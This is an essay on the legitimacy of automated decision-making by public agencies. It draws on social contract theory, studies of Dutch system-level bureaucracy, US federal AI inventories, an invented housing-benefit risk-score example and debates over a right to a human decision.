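# The smart social contract: citizens, automated administration and human oversight

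## What automated administration changes between citizens and the state

Automated administration is the use of software by public bodies to make, or largely determine, decisions about people. Most of these decisions are routine, such as whether a family gets child benefit, how much tax a person owes, whether a driver has to pay a fine, or whose claim an investigator looks at. Some agencies began moving this work onto computers in the 1960s, at first to store files and print letters. Several large agencies now also use computers to make fully automated decisions, meaning that no official weighs the outcome before it reaches the person concerned.

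Businesses use similar software, but people cannot leave the state as they can leave a business. A customer who dislikes how a bank's software treats them can switch banks, but a taxpayer has no other tax office to go to. Evaluating a public system therefore requires asking both whether it works well and on what terms the people subject to it have reason to accept it.

### The social contract as a test

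The social contract is an old idea in political philosophy that power over people needs their agreement, or at least terms they would have reason to agree to. The website E-International Relations describes it as an account of legitimacy, meaning the moral entitlement to hold and use power over others, that starts from people who are by nature free and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* says the approach is distinctive because it bases justification on rational agreement among the people concerned rather than on an outside truth. In T. M. Scanlon's version, justification comes from the absence of grounds for rejecting the terms.

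According to EBSCO's *Social contract (political philosophy)*, Thomas Hobbes thought people needed a strong central authority because life without one would be a state of conflict. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes John Locke's view that only the "consent of Free-men" could make them members of a government. Jean-Jacques Rousseau located freedom in a "general will" with which individuals align their own interests. In the twentieth century, John Rawls wanted citizens to justify certain laws to one another by the political values they share, not by the religious or moral doctrines that divide them. A contributor to Syndicate's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* doubts that this can work in a society as divided as most are now.

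The social contract test is whether the state could offer each person under an automated system, including anyone it refuses, a reason to accept it. The test applies even though nobody has signed a contract with a benefits agency. A parent might readily accept a computer that applies one published child-benefit rule to everybody, but would have much less reason to accept a refusal that no one at the agency can explain. Other theories of legitimacy put less weight on agreement, and they do not all lead to the same conclusion about automated government.

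Here, "smart social contract" means the terms on which citizens could accept automated government. A 2024 conference paper used the phrase differently, for agreements between a state and its citizens that run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers share and that can carry out coded terms automatically. *Governance in Blockchain Technologies & Social Contract Theories* (Reijers, O'Brolcháin and Haynes, 2016) had already compared blockchain governance with the ideas of Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls.

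### Kinds of system

Fixed-rule software carries out instructions that people wrote in advance. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a clear example, the Dutch speeding fine. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and the computers of a central collection agency use the file to issue a fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum, whatever the circumstances.

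Developers build a model that learns from data by supplying past cases instead of writing a rule. A training process adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those cases. The output is often a risk score, which estimates how likely a person or case is to have some feature, such as involvement in fraud. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the US Department of Justice has reported machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Such software may affect whom the state investigates even if it never issues a decision.

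A language model is trained to read and write text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools so that it can carry out a task in steps. It might open a file, read the letters in it, check a register, draft a reply and send it. The closest public example may be a pair of tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that staff there use them to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. FedScoop does not call the tools agents, but comparing free text with a policy suits language models better than fixed rules.

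Agencies mix these techniques. The Dutch tax administration calculates tax by formula and uses separate fraud-risk rules to select returns for an official to check. It has announced that data analysis will replace those rules. The tax formula would stay the same, but the grounds for suspecting a taxpayer would change.

### How widely governments use them

The United States publishes an unusually detailed inventory of federal AI uses. The version updated by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses. Agencies labelled 445 of these "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Government Executive (2026) found that 215 of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including a call-centre voice bot.

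The inventory covers uses at every stage from planning to retirement, so Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, refer to "active or planned" uses even as they object to the sensitive functions on the list. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. It also reports growth of 105% in a year, compared with Brookings' 69%, because the two start from different totals. The Forum counts 1,757 uses for 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the growth also reflects changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported but had not greatly changed what it did.

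The count leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in a separate, consolidated form. OMB reports that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. The high-impact label is also narrow. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that had lost their earlier risk label. For more than half of them, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a human, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

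The literature contains no directly comparable count for any other country. The nearest figures are older Dutch ones, which count decisions instead of systems. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014, in a scheme with just under two million claimants, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Both rely on conventional calculation that few people would call AI. An inventory of AI will therefore tend to miss the oldest and largest part of automated administration. The American total overstates how much AI is running and gives little indication of how many decisions ordinary software already makes.

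### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, gave the standard account of how agencies came to work this way. They began from Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official such as a welfare worker, tax inspector or police officer who meets citizens in person. These officials have discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes based on the particular case. Lipsky argued that they in effect make policy, because the rules never cover every case.

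Officials who awarded Dutch student grants used to judge whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough. They often knew the students, and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis attribute what followed to a technical pressure to standardise each step that comes before an automated one. Printed decisions require fixed categories, which in turn require fixed questions on the form. By the early 1980s the official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A detailed new statute removed even that role in 1986. Clerks then typed in the forms and the computer decided,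 and a person looked at the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Ten years later students were beginning to enter their own data, and the agency was linking its systems to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the process | Decides |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
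| Core staff | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in the single case |

Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge had the last word. That year the legislature moved such traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a new information system was introduced at the same time. Under the old procedure, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might pay less. The new law did not allow for this, and the agency handling the fines had no means of considering such evidence.

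Bovens and Zouridis also see benefits in automation. Software does not take into account who came by car, as an official looking out of the window might. They cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when expert systems support them fully. The same research found most errors where the support was partial and officials relied on it too heavily, so the half-automated office may be the worst of the three. They limit their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. Laws with an if/then structure are much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh.

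### Four changes for the citizen

When the state automates administration, errors repeat across many cases, and discretion shifts from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Citizens find it harder to get reasons for decisions and may have nobody to ask.

When a program misapplies a rule, it wrongs everyone in the same situation, not just the people in one official's caseload, until somebody corrects the code. This happened to welfare recipients under Australia's Robodebt scheme. Mistakes can also spread between agencies that share data. In the Netherlands, the tax assessment also fixes a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use to calculate means-tested benefits. Zouridis and his co-authors found that some systems could not delete a decision after the agency had withdrawn it, and that staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong.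 Automation also applies correct rules to everyone, and one repair can help thousands of people, but somebody has to notice the error first without a caseworker reading the files.

When software replaces caseworkers, someone still has to decide what a vague term in the statute means. In a system-level agency, that person is a designer, a legal specialist or an IT expert who never meets a claimant. The designers of the Dutch student-finance system, for example, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected the interpretation they chose. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues had added data analysts to the group that exercises discretion, because analysts look for the patterns that mark a case as suspicious. Ministers and senior managers keep formal authority because they still have to approve new applications, though Zouridis and colleagues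 think political control of IT specialists is quite limited in practice. Some studies they review don't fit the theory that discretion moves to these specialists. Some found that inspectors acted strategically to protect their room for judgement, and one concluded that discretion at the operational level had become hidden but had not moved.

Brookings contrasts an ordinary database query, which an administrator can trace step by step, with an AI system that suggests denying a benefit, where the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. The contrast is fair, but it overstates how traceable older software is. In both Dutch cases, child benefit and income tax, the decision rules were "virtually untraceable", and the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate them from programs that had grown by additions over many years. Learned models worsen a problem that already existed. Caputo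 (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the word "scrutability" to cover both whether outsiders can understand the grounds of a decision and whether they can identify who is responsible for it. Caputo is hopeful that AI could improve both by translating technical records into plain terms and exposing hidden assumptions. This proposal would need testing in each field of administration.

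When the Dutch collection agency began sending automated traffic fines, the notice gave no telephone number because the agency did not think the people it fined should be able to reach it. It later saw a need for more contact. Staff numbers also matter, and Caputo points out that the US government is cutting its expert workforce just as it takes up AI. In the system-level agency that Bovens and Zouridis describe, help-desk staff give information and assistance, but a citizen who wants an official to look at the decision itself has to file a complaint or a formal objection.

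## Testing whether the state is entitled to decide by machine

Accurate software and staff who are easy to reach do not settle whether an agency was entitled to hand decisions to a machine. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the literature on automated decisions has largely neglected this question. Researchers have proposed many statistical criteria for fair decisions but have often assumed that the people running the system should have power over others.

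### Legitimacy, good performance and public belief

Stone and Mittelstadt rely on the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may hold a power, how they must use it, and what ends they may pursue with it. Legitimacy concerns who may hold it. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how it is used, so they do not show that the person using it was entitled to it. A skilled investor who cares about a spendthrift friend would probably manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over.

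How well an agency uses a power can still affect whether it is entitled to that power. A legislature may grant a power on condition that the agency uses it fairly, and an agency that breaks the condition acts outside its authority. It can also be right, all things considered, to let an illegitimate government use its power. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa enforcing its laws against murder.

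Some philosophers reject this separation and hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) opposes that view, and cites Holm's claim that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of algorithms in referral decisions. Admittedly, the spendthrift friend example proves less about the state than about private life, because the friend can manage the money alone, whereas nobody can award themselves a housing benefit. Somebody has to hold the power to award it, and competence is a sensible ground for choosing who. But it cannot be the only ground, because a consultancy with a more accurate model would then be entitled to start refusing people's claims on its own initiative.

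Legitimacy also differs from the public's belief in it, though social scientists following Max Weber often study that belief under the same name. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct became known. They expect such misplaced trust to be especially common with automated systems, because people seldom re-examine a service they use every day, computers look objective, and vendors often keep the workings secret. Surveys of public acceptance are therefore weak evidence that the state is entitled to decide by machine, though a hostile public can force an agency to change what it does.

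### An invented housing-benefit system

Suppose a national housing office pays part of the rent of 10,000 low-income tenants. One program calculates each payment from rent, income and household size, using a formula that parliament wrote into the statute. The statute also lets the office suspend a payment when it has "reasonable doubt" about a claim. Caseworkers used to judge when doubt was reasonable. The office now buys a risk score for each claim from a private vendor, which trained a model on earlier fraud investigations. A second program suspends payment on every claim that scores above a cut-off until the tenant sends new documents. One tenant, a cleaner whose hours change every week, loses six weeks of support this way although her claim is correct.

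Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 claims are false. The results then depend on where the vendor sets the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Claims suspended | False claims caught | Honest tenants suspended | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 60 | 90 | 140 |
| Low | 500 | 120 | 380 | 80 |

The low cut-off catches 60 more false claims and suspends 290 more honest tenants, or nearly five honest tenants for each extra false claim caught. The vendor delivers the software with the low cut-off, and nobody at the office changes the setting.

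### Consent

If a person freely hands over some control of her life, the power she grants is an extension of her own freedom. This holds only if she knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. The cleaner did not know that the office scored her claim. Even if she had ticked a box accepting "automated checks", Stone and Mittelstadt think informed consent would arguably require information about the training data, how the model fits into the office's other systems, and what this is likely to mean for someone like her. Better documents could help, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that part of the public will never understand such systems well enough to consent.

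Her dependence on the benefit is a harder obstacle. Only one office pays it, and if she refuses to tick the box she may lose her home. Ticking it under those conditions shows that she needs the money, but is little evidence of whether she accepts the system. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people with the least money and standing have the fewest alternatives. If legitimacy rested on consent, these people would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. This problem is older than computers, since the cleaner had no choice about her human caseworker either.

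Consent can help legitimate a system when refusing has few consequences. If the office offered to collect payslips directly from employers, a tenant's agreement would count for something as long as posting the payslips stayed just as quick and aroused no suspicion. The journal version of the paper, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), accepts that consent can legitimate some systems, though their number is seriously limited.

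### Public reason

Rawls's theory of public reason requires constitutional essentials, such as basic rights and the roles of the main institutions, to be justified by reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept, rather than by actual agreement. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss Reuben Binns's proposal to extend this requirement to algorithmic decisions, so that decision-makers and the people they affect have common ground when they disagree.

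The requirement is useful for ruling out unacceptable criteria. Tenants of any faith or party can see why a rent subsidy should depend on rent, income and household size. They could not all accept a score that marked people down for attending a particular place of worship, even if it predicted fraud well.

Public reason does not tell the office where to put the cut-off. One reasonable citizen may think that catching 60 more false claims does not justify suspending another 290 honest tenants. Another may fear that taxpayers will stop supporting a benefit with visible fraud in it. Both appeal to fairness and the careful use of public money, but they disagree about the facts and about how much weight each value deserves. Rawls wanted public reasons to be complete, meaning that people could use them to answer most questions without relying on anyone's private doctrine. He limited this requirement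 to fundamentals because completeness is much harder to achieve on detailed questions. Stone and Mittelstadt find the same difficulty in tools that predict reoffending, where someone has to weigh wrongful detention against public safety.

They allow for exceptions, such as people in one profession, who may share enough beliefs to settle more questions between them. Iason Gabriel has also argued that some technical systems now belong to the basic structure of society, which is where public reason works best. A national housing benefit might qualify. Public reason could then establish that the office owes every tenant equal treatment and a hearing, but it would still leave open the choice between 90 and 380 honest tenants.

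### Democratic authorisation

When reasonable people disagree, somebody still has to choose. Defenders of democratic authorisation object to power because it lets some people decide for others, not because it limits freedom, which every shared rule does. Their answer is to give each citizen equal influence over the choice. Having representatives is compatible with this equality if they remain answerable to voters. Stone and Mittelstadt take the conditions for this from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Voters must be able to choose their representatives in free and fair elections, choose between announced policies, and contest what the representatives do in office.

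Parliament can let an official set the cut-off. Legislatures let insurance companies set premiums within rules on capital and discrimination, without voting on each premium. Parliament could likewise allow the housing office to suspend payments on the basis of a score, limit each suspension to two weeks, cap the share of honest tenants whose payments may be suspended, and name the official who chooses the cut-off within that cap. Specialists would build the model. The cleaner might still think the law too harsh, but through her vote she would have had the same say in it as anyone else.

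In the example, parliament did none of this. It authorised the office to act on reasonable doubt, and the vendor's default setting determined what counted as reasonable doubt.

Even a detailed statute would leave two problems. The first is that tenants who need help with the rent usually have less time, money and political influence than other citizens. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a fairly equal process confers some legitimacy and a very unequal one confers none. The second, which they also admit, is that equal influence does not guarantee fair results. A majority of homeowners could follow every procedure and still vote for a cut-off that suspends thousands of honest tenants. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore still require public reason for constitutional essentials, including basic rights that no majority may vote away.

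### Whether an old power needs new authority

The housing office might reply that it has had the power to suspend payments for decades and has only changed its tools. Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree. They do not ask for a second authorisation of a power that is already legitimate, and they think many insurers, lenders and employers who use automated systems may need nothing new. But if automation changes who holds power over a person, or what kind of power they hold, they think it creates a new relation that needs its own authority. Their example is COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence that the state had held over detention, and judges could now rely on scores that made their decisions more complex and less transparent.

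The housing vendor is in Northpointe's position, because it turned the words "reasonable doubt" into a number. Programmers can make policy without any machine learning. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that the state had never opened to public comment. The system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid cover by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It also denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in breach of Colorado law. Furendal, in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, expects a few multinational companies to build most public-sector AI for a world market, which would put the people making such choices even further from the legislature whose law they are interpreting.

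Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, denies that AI creates a need for new legitimation. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the argument is that governments either use AI within systems that are already coercive or use it without making coercion more pervasive, so nothing new needs justifying. They reply that coercion is irrelevant, because adding a new party or a new kind of power to a relation makes it a new relation.

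Their answer works for the vendor, but if any change of parties calls for new authority, parliament would also have to vote on every new caseworker, which it does not do. A narrower rule would keep what is plausible in both positions by requiring fresh authority only when someone outside the chain of public responsibility settles a question that the law left open, or when the agency can now do something to people that it could not do before. Under this rule, the office needs no new authority for the program that applies the rent formula. It does need authority for the cut-off, and perhaps also for scoring all 10,000 tenants every month, since caseworkers never had time to review every tenant.

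The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Himmelreich wants to make the existing administration more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt also want existing legislatures and regulators to do the authorising.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Citizens can hardly be said to authorise decisions that nobody can follow. Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that automation may lead to such decisions. He uses "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part in public decisions.

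The argument is modelled on David Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better than others at finding good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists the conclusion because citizens must also be able to understand and accept the reasons for what the state does to them. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the wise and argues as follows:

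1. A decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's scope for doing either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

The first premise assumes that legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. Danaher thinks that to respect the cleaner as a moral equal, the office would have to let her examine and dispute the factors that led to the suspension, though he does not require every citizen to read code. It would not be enough for her to know that the score picks out likely fraud. This standard is demanding, and many human decisions would fail it too.

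The second premise is a factual claim. Danaher illustrates it with Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers understand the purpose, which is to waste less and move stock faster, but they cannot find anything without the software. He fears that governments could drift into the same position by making a series of sensible purchases. Transparency laws might prevent this in principle. The obstacles are trade secrets and official secrecy, models that generate their own rules from data, and the habit of building each new program on top of older ones.

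The premise is much weaker for simple fixed rules. The cleaner can check a published rent formula by hand, which she could not do with a caseworker's hunch, so she may understand the calculation better once it is automated. But fixed rules do not always stay this simple. The Dutch agencies, for example, could no longer trace their own decision rules.

Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms. An understaffed tax office could use them to find evasion that its officials would miss, and lost tax means worse public services. He weighs these gains against the loss of comprehension and participation. He also doubts that a human reviewer would remove the threat, since the reviewer may not understand the model either. If only a few experts can understand it, citizens come to depend on them, which is the rule by the wise that Estlund rejected.

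Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government goes on to violate the public's rights and its own obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards developed for human government apply to them with less force, and that showing rule by algorithm to be illegitimate requires new grounds.

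Although the program owes the cleaner nothing, the housing officials who run it must still give her reasons, treat like cases alike and hear her objection. If they cannot do these things because they do not understand the score, they are in breach of their duties. Volkov's doubt matters most for an imagined state in which no human institution is responsible for the algorithm. For ordinary agencies, the useful part is the demand to name the duty. Someone who complains that the system is a "black box" then has to say, for example, that no official could tell the cleaner which fact about her claim gave rise to doubt. Some secrecy might breach no duty, such as withholding an exact fraud indicator from claimants while an independent tribunal can inspect it.

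### Expertise and discretion as terms of the grant

Calo and Citron start from American constitutional law. The Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, yet agencies make binding rules and decide cases. The courts have accepted this for practical reasons. In *Mistretta v. United States* the Supreme Court held that "Congress simply cannot do its job absent an ability to delegate power", and it requires Congress to provide little more than an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The usual justification is that agencies can build expertise that a legislature lacks and use discretion to fit their decisions to changing circumstances. An agency gives up both when it buys a system that its staff do not understand and cannot depart from. Calo and Citron conclude that buying such a system weakens the case for having the agency at all.

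In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed, and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. On cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants found and, in many instances, lacked the expertise to find them. A court ordered the agency to stop using the system.

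Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think machine learning can satisfy the rules on delegation, because developers must give a learning system an objective, which can serve as the intelligible principle those rules require. They also argue that an algorithm has no interests of its own, unlike a private company to which the state hands power. Calo and Citron doubt that giving a program a quantity to maximise is like giving officials an instruction. They add that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test with the reasons for having it, since an agency might pass the test after losing the expertise that justified the delegation.

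Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise concerns how an agency uses its power, so it cannot entitle the agency to that power. This seems to miss part of the argument. If the legislature delegated a decision to an agency because it had expert staff, their expertise is a condition of the delegation, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an agency can lose its authority by breaking such conditions.

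On this reading, the argument applies more narrowly than Calo and Citron's title suggests. It is strong in Arkansas, where the state had relied on nurses' professional judgement, but has little force against the Dutch student-grant statute of 1986, which had left officials no discretion to give up. Calo and Citron also acknowledge that their examples come mainly from state agencies while their constitutional theory concerns federal ones, so they have to assume that the two are alike. They accept that agencies can use software, but want them to choose tools that increase the expertise and responsiveness on which the agencies' authority rests.

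### Pettit's argument from contestation

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism, explains differently what is wrong with unchecked power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in her life arbitrarily, even if they never do. A slave with a kindly master may go unpunished for years but is still unfree, because his treatment depends on the master's goodwill.

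Government interferes in people's lives through taxes and laws, so Pettit needs a way to tell when its power is arbitrary. He considers power arbitrary unless the people subject to it can effectively contest its use when it goes against their interests or ideas. They need not have consented in advance. To contest a decision, they need to know the reasons for it, and they need a channel for challenging it and a forum that will hear them properly and can change the result.

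For the housing office, this means that accuracy is not enough. A tenant who cannot challenge a highly accurate score is in the position of the slave with the kindly master. Contestation also lets her address her own rent directly, whereas at a general election she has one vote among millions, most of them cast on other matters.

One weakness of the argument is that a right to challenge does little for tenants who are too frightened, ill or busy to use it. Another is that a challenge to a single decision leaves the cut-off unchanged. If the cleaner proves her income and gets her money back, the other 379 honest tenants must still each do the same. Someone, perhaps a tenants' association or a public body, must also be able to contest the rule itself on behalf of them all.

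Wielinga and Buijsman go further than Pettit, for whom an effective power to object afterwards can be enough to stop a decision being arbitrary. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, for whom justice includes taking part in determining one's own actions and the conditions in which one acts. They infer that the people whose actions a system shapes should share in governing its development and use.

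### The case for automated decisions

Supporters of automation can reply that human officials, whom the objections so far tend to treat as a safe starting point, themselves threaten democratic control. Parliament cannot pay housing benefit itself, so it acts through a minister, an agency and then hundreds of caseworkers, any of whom may replace its policy with their own. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants because they could sew were applying a rule that no legislature had passed, and voters could not remove those officials. A program that applies the enacted formula to everyone removes this unelected layer. When parliament amends the formula, every tenant can get the new amount from the same day, and anyone with a few test cases can check whether the office has applied it.

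In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) expects responsible automation to advance the democratic principles behind administrative law. He writes that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" because of their mathematical properties. His main reservation is that an automated state could lack empathy, though he warns against exaggerating how much empathy human bureaucracies show.

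Danaher reports a related argument by Tal Zarsky, who thinks that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from the officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that prefers human officials, whose bias favours it. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because developers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful developers could reduce the problem.

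Automation can also make a hidden choice explicit. Each caseworker who suspended claims on "reasonable doubt" was in effect using a personal cut-off, which they probably could not have stated. Automation requires somebody to write the cut-off down, and Parliament can debate whether to suspend 90 honest tenants or 380 only once that has happened.

These are good reasons to automate the rent formula, where parliament has settled the question and anyone can compare the code with the statute, but they do not apply to the vendor's score. The model learned from past fraud investigations, so at best it reproduces the investigators' choices about whom to pursue. If they distrusted people with irregular pay, the office now applies that distrust to every tenant, though parliament never voted for it. Furendal similarly suggests that rule-based systems may suffice for routine, low-stakes decisions if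 they are transparent and accountable. On this view, decisions that involve value judgements cannot be left entirely to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone judging whether an agency is entitled to automate a decision should be able to answer these questions from documents and interviews:

1. Which legal provision allows the agency to make this decision, and does it cover making it by software? A general power to buy equipment would not cover the housing office's cut-off. If authority is missing, the agency may still have good reason to keep paying people while it seeks it.
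2. Which questions did the law leave open, and who answered them? The assessor should have a name for each one, including the cut-off, the training data and the length of a suspension. Where the name belongs to a vendor, a responsible official should have examined the choice and approved it.
3. What can the agency now do to people that it could not do before?
4. What reason could the agency give to a person it refuses, and would that reason make sense to someone who does not share the agency's politics or trust its supplier?
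5. If the agency relies on consent, what happens to a person who says no?
6. Which duties to the public can officials no longer perform because they do not understand the system?
7. Can the agency's own staff explain a result and find an error without calling the vendor?
8. Can the person affected get the decision changed, and can anybody get the underlying rule changed?
9. How closely did officials follow the law before automation? Without this comparison, an assessor may condemn a program for departures from the statute that were more common, and harder to detect, when people made the decisions.

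## Choosing which decisions must stay with people

Automating a decision can be wrong even when a legislature has authorised it. Many people think a human should make some decisions, such as whether to deport someone or take a child into care, however good the software and however clear the statute. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of this idea. The law might give people a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, or to opt out and have a human decide from the start. It might also exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. Anyone designing a public system has to settle these exclusions early, because they determine which decisions the software can make.

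### Huq's objection to a general right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that no such general right exists. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still considers Huq's treatment of the question the most systematic, although the technology has changed greatly since 2020.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. Machines might be less accurate across the whole population. They might deny people the chance to take part and offer reasons. Their way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it lacks individual consideration or reasoned judgement. Their spread might have wider effects, particularly on who holds power. Huq finds that none of these supports a general right. He adds that people are involved in designing and running every such tool, so the dispute is about when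 humans take part.

Insisting on human decisions can also make people worse off. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if about 24% of the claims it rates as 24% likely to be false are false. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that this is a right to be treated by a sound instrument, not a right to a correct result. The essay warns that individual appeals to humans can increase errors. For example, if most of the parents who challenge low school grades are wealthy, and the grades were right, lenient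 reviewers will add mistakes.

Calibration does not determine where to put a cut-off. In the invented housing office, even if a score correctly gave each of the 500 claims above the low cut-off a 24% chance of being false, 380 honest tenants would still lose their payments.

Calibration also requires finding out what really happened. Fraud investigators sometimes do, but a government that refuses an asylum seeker seldom learns whether she was in danger at home, so it can hardly check how well a score predicted that danger. This would be true even if the model reasoned about the evidence better than any judge.

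Huq accepts that machines should not be used where there is no suitable quantity to predict, or where the decision involves morally charged judgements. These exceptions could cover much of public administration. His critique is therefore strongest against a universal right to a human decision, and the usual arguments for human decisions may still succeed in particular fields.

### Dignity

Someone who may lose her liberty or her home is arguably owed the attention of another person, who can understand what the loss means because they could suffer it too. A program that sorts her by her characteristics treats her as an example of a type. This objection applies even if the program makes no mistakes.

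But officials sort people into categories too. The Dutch student-grant officials often knew the applicants and still gave girls less. Some people would also rather not talk to an official. A man who has to explain his debts or his incontinence may find a form less humiliating than an interview. For routine entitlements, paying people quickly and correctly probably shows them more respect than having a conversation with them.

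The argument is more persuasive when a decision judges someone's conduct. Suspending a tenant's payments for suspected fraud is close to accusing her of lying, and removing a child usually implies that a parent has failed. People make accusations, and whoever makes one should be prepared to defend it to the accused. That seems a good reason to have an official make it, even when software has found the evidence.

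### Equity in the hard case

Aristotle gave the classic account of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters human affairs vary too much for a general rule to be right every time. When a rule covers a case it should not, the lawmaker need not have made a mistake, and the judge corrects the rule by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present.

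The Dutch driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing had a case like this, but after 1990 the agency had no means of considering it. Australia's aged-care assessment tool raises the same problem. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors cannot change the tool's results even when they think them clinically inappropriate.

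Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, apply the argument to Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. They first imagine a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a database, where a computer can check eligibility as well as a person can. They then imagine one for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, which requires a judgement about each applicant's life. They want people to make that judgement, partly because software is rarely capable of nuanced assessment, though this reason weakens as software improves.

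A better reason to leave equity to people is that it is a power to set aside the legislature's words. This reason would hold even if a program could spot every unusual case. A program with that power could stop applying a condition to every carer in the country overnight, without anyone having decided to repeal it. An official who makes an exception changes one outcome and has to justify it. Software can flag the case and draft the argument for an exception, but a person with legal authority should decide whether to depart from the statute.

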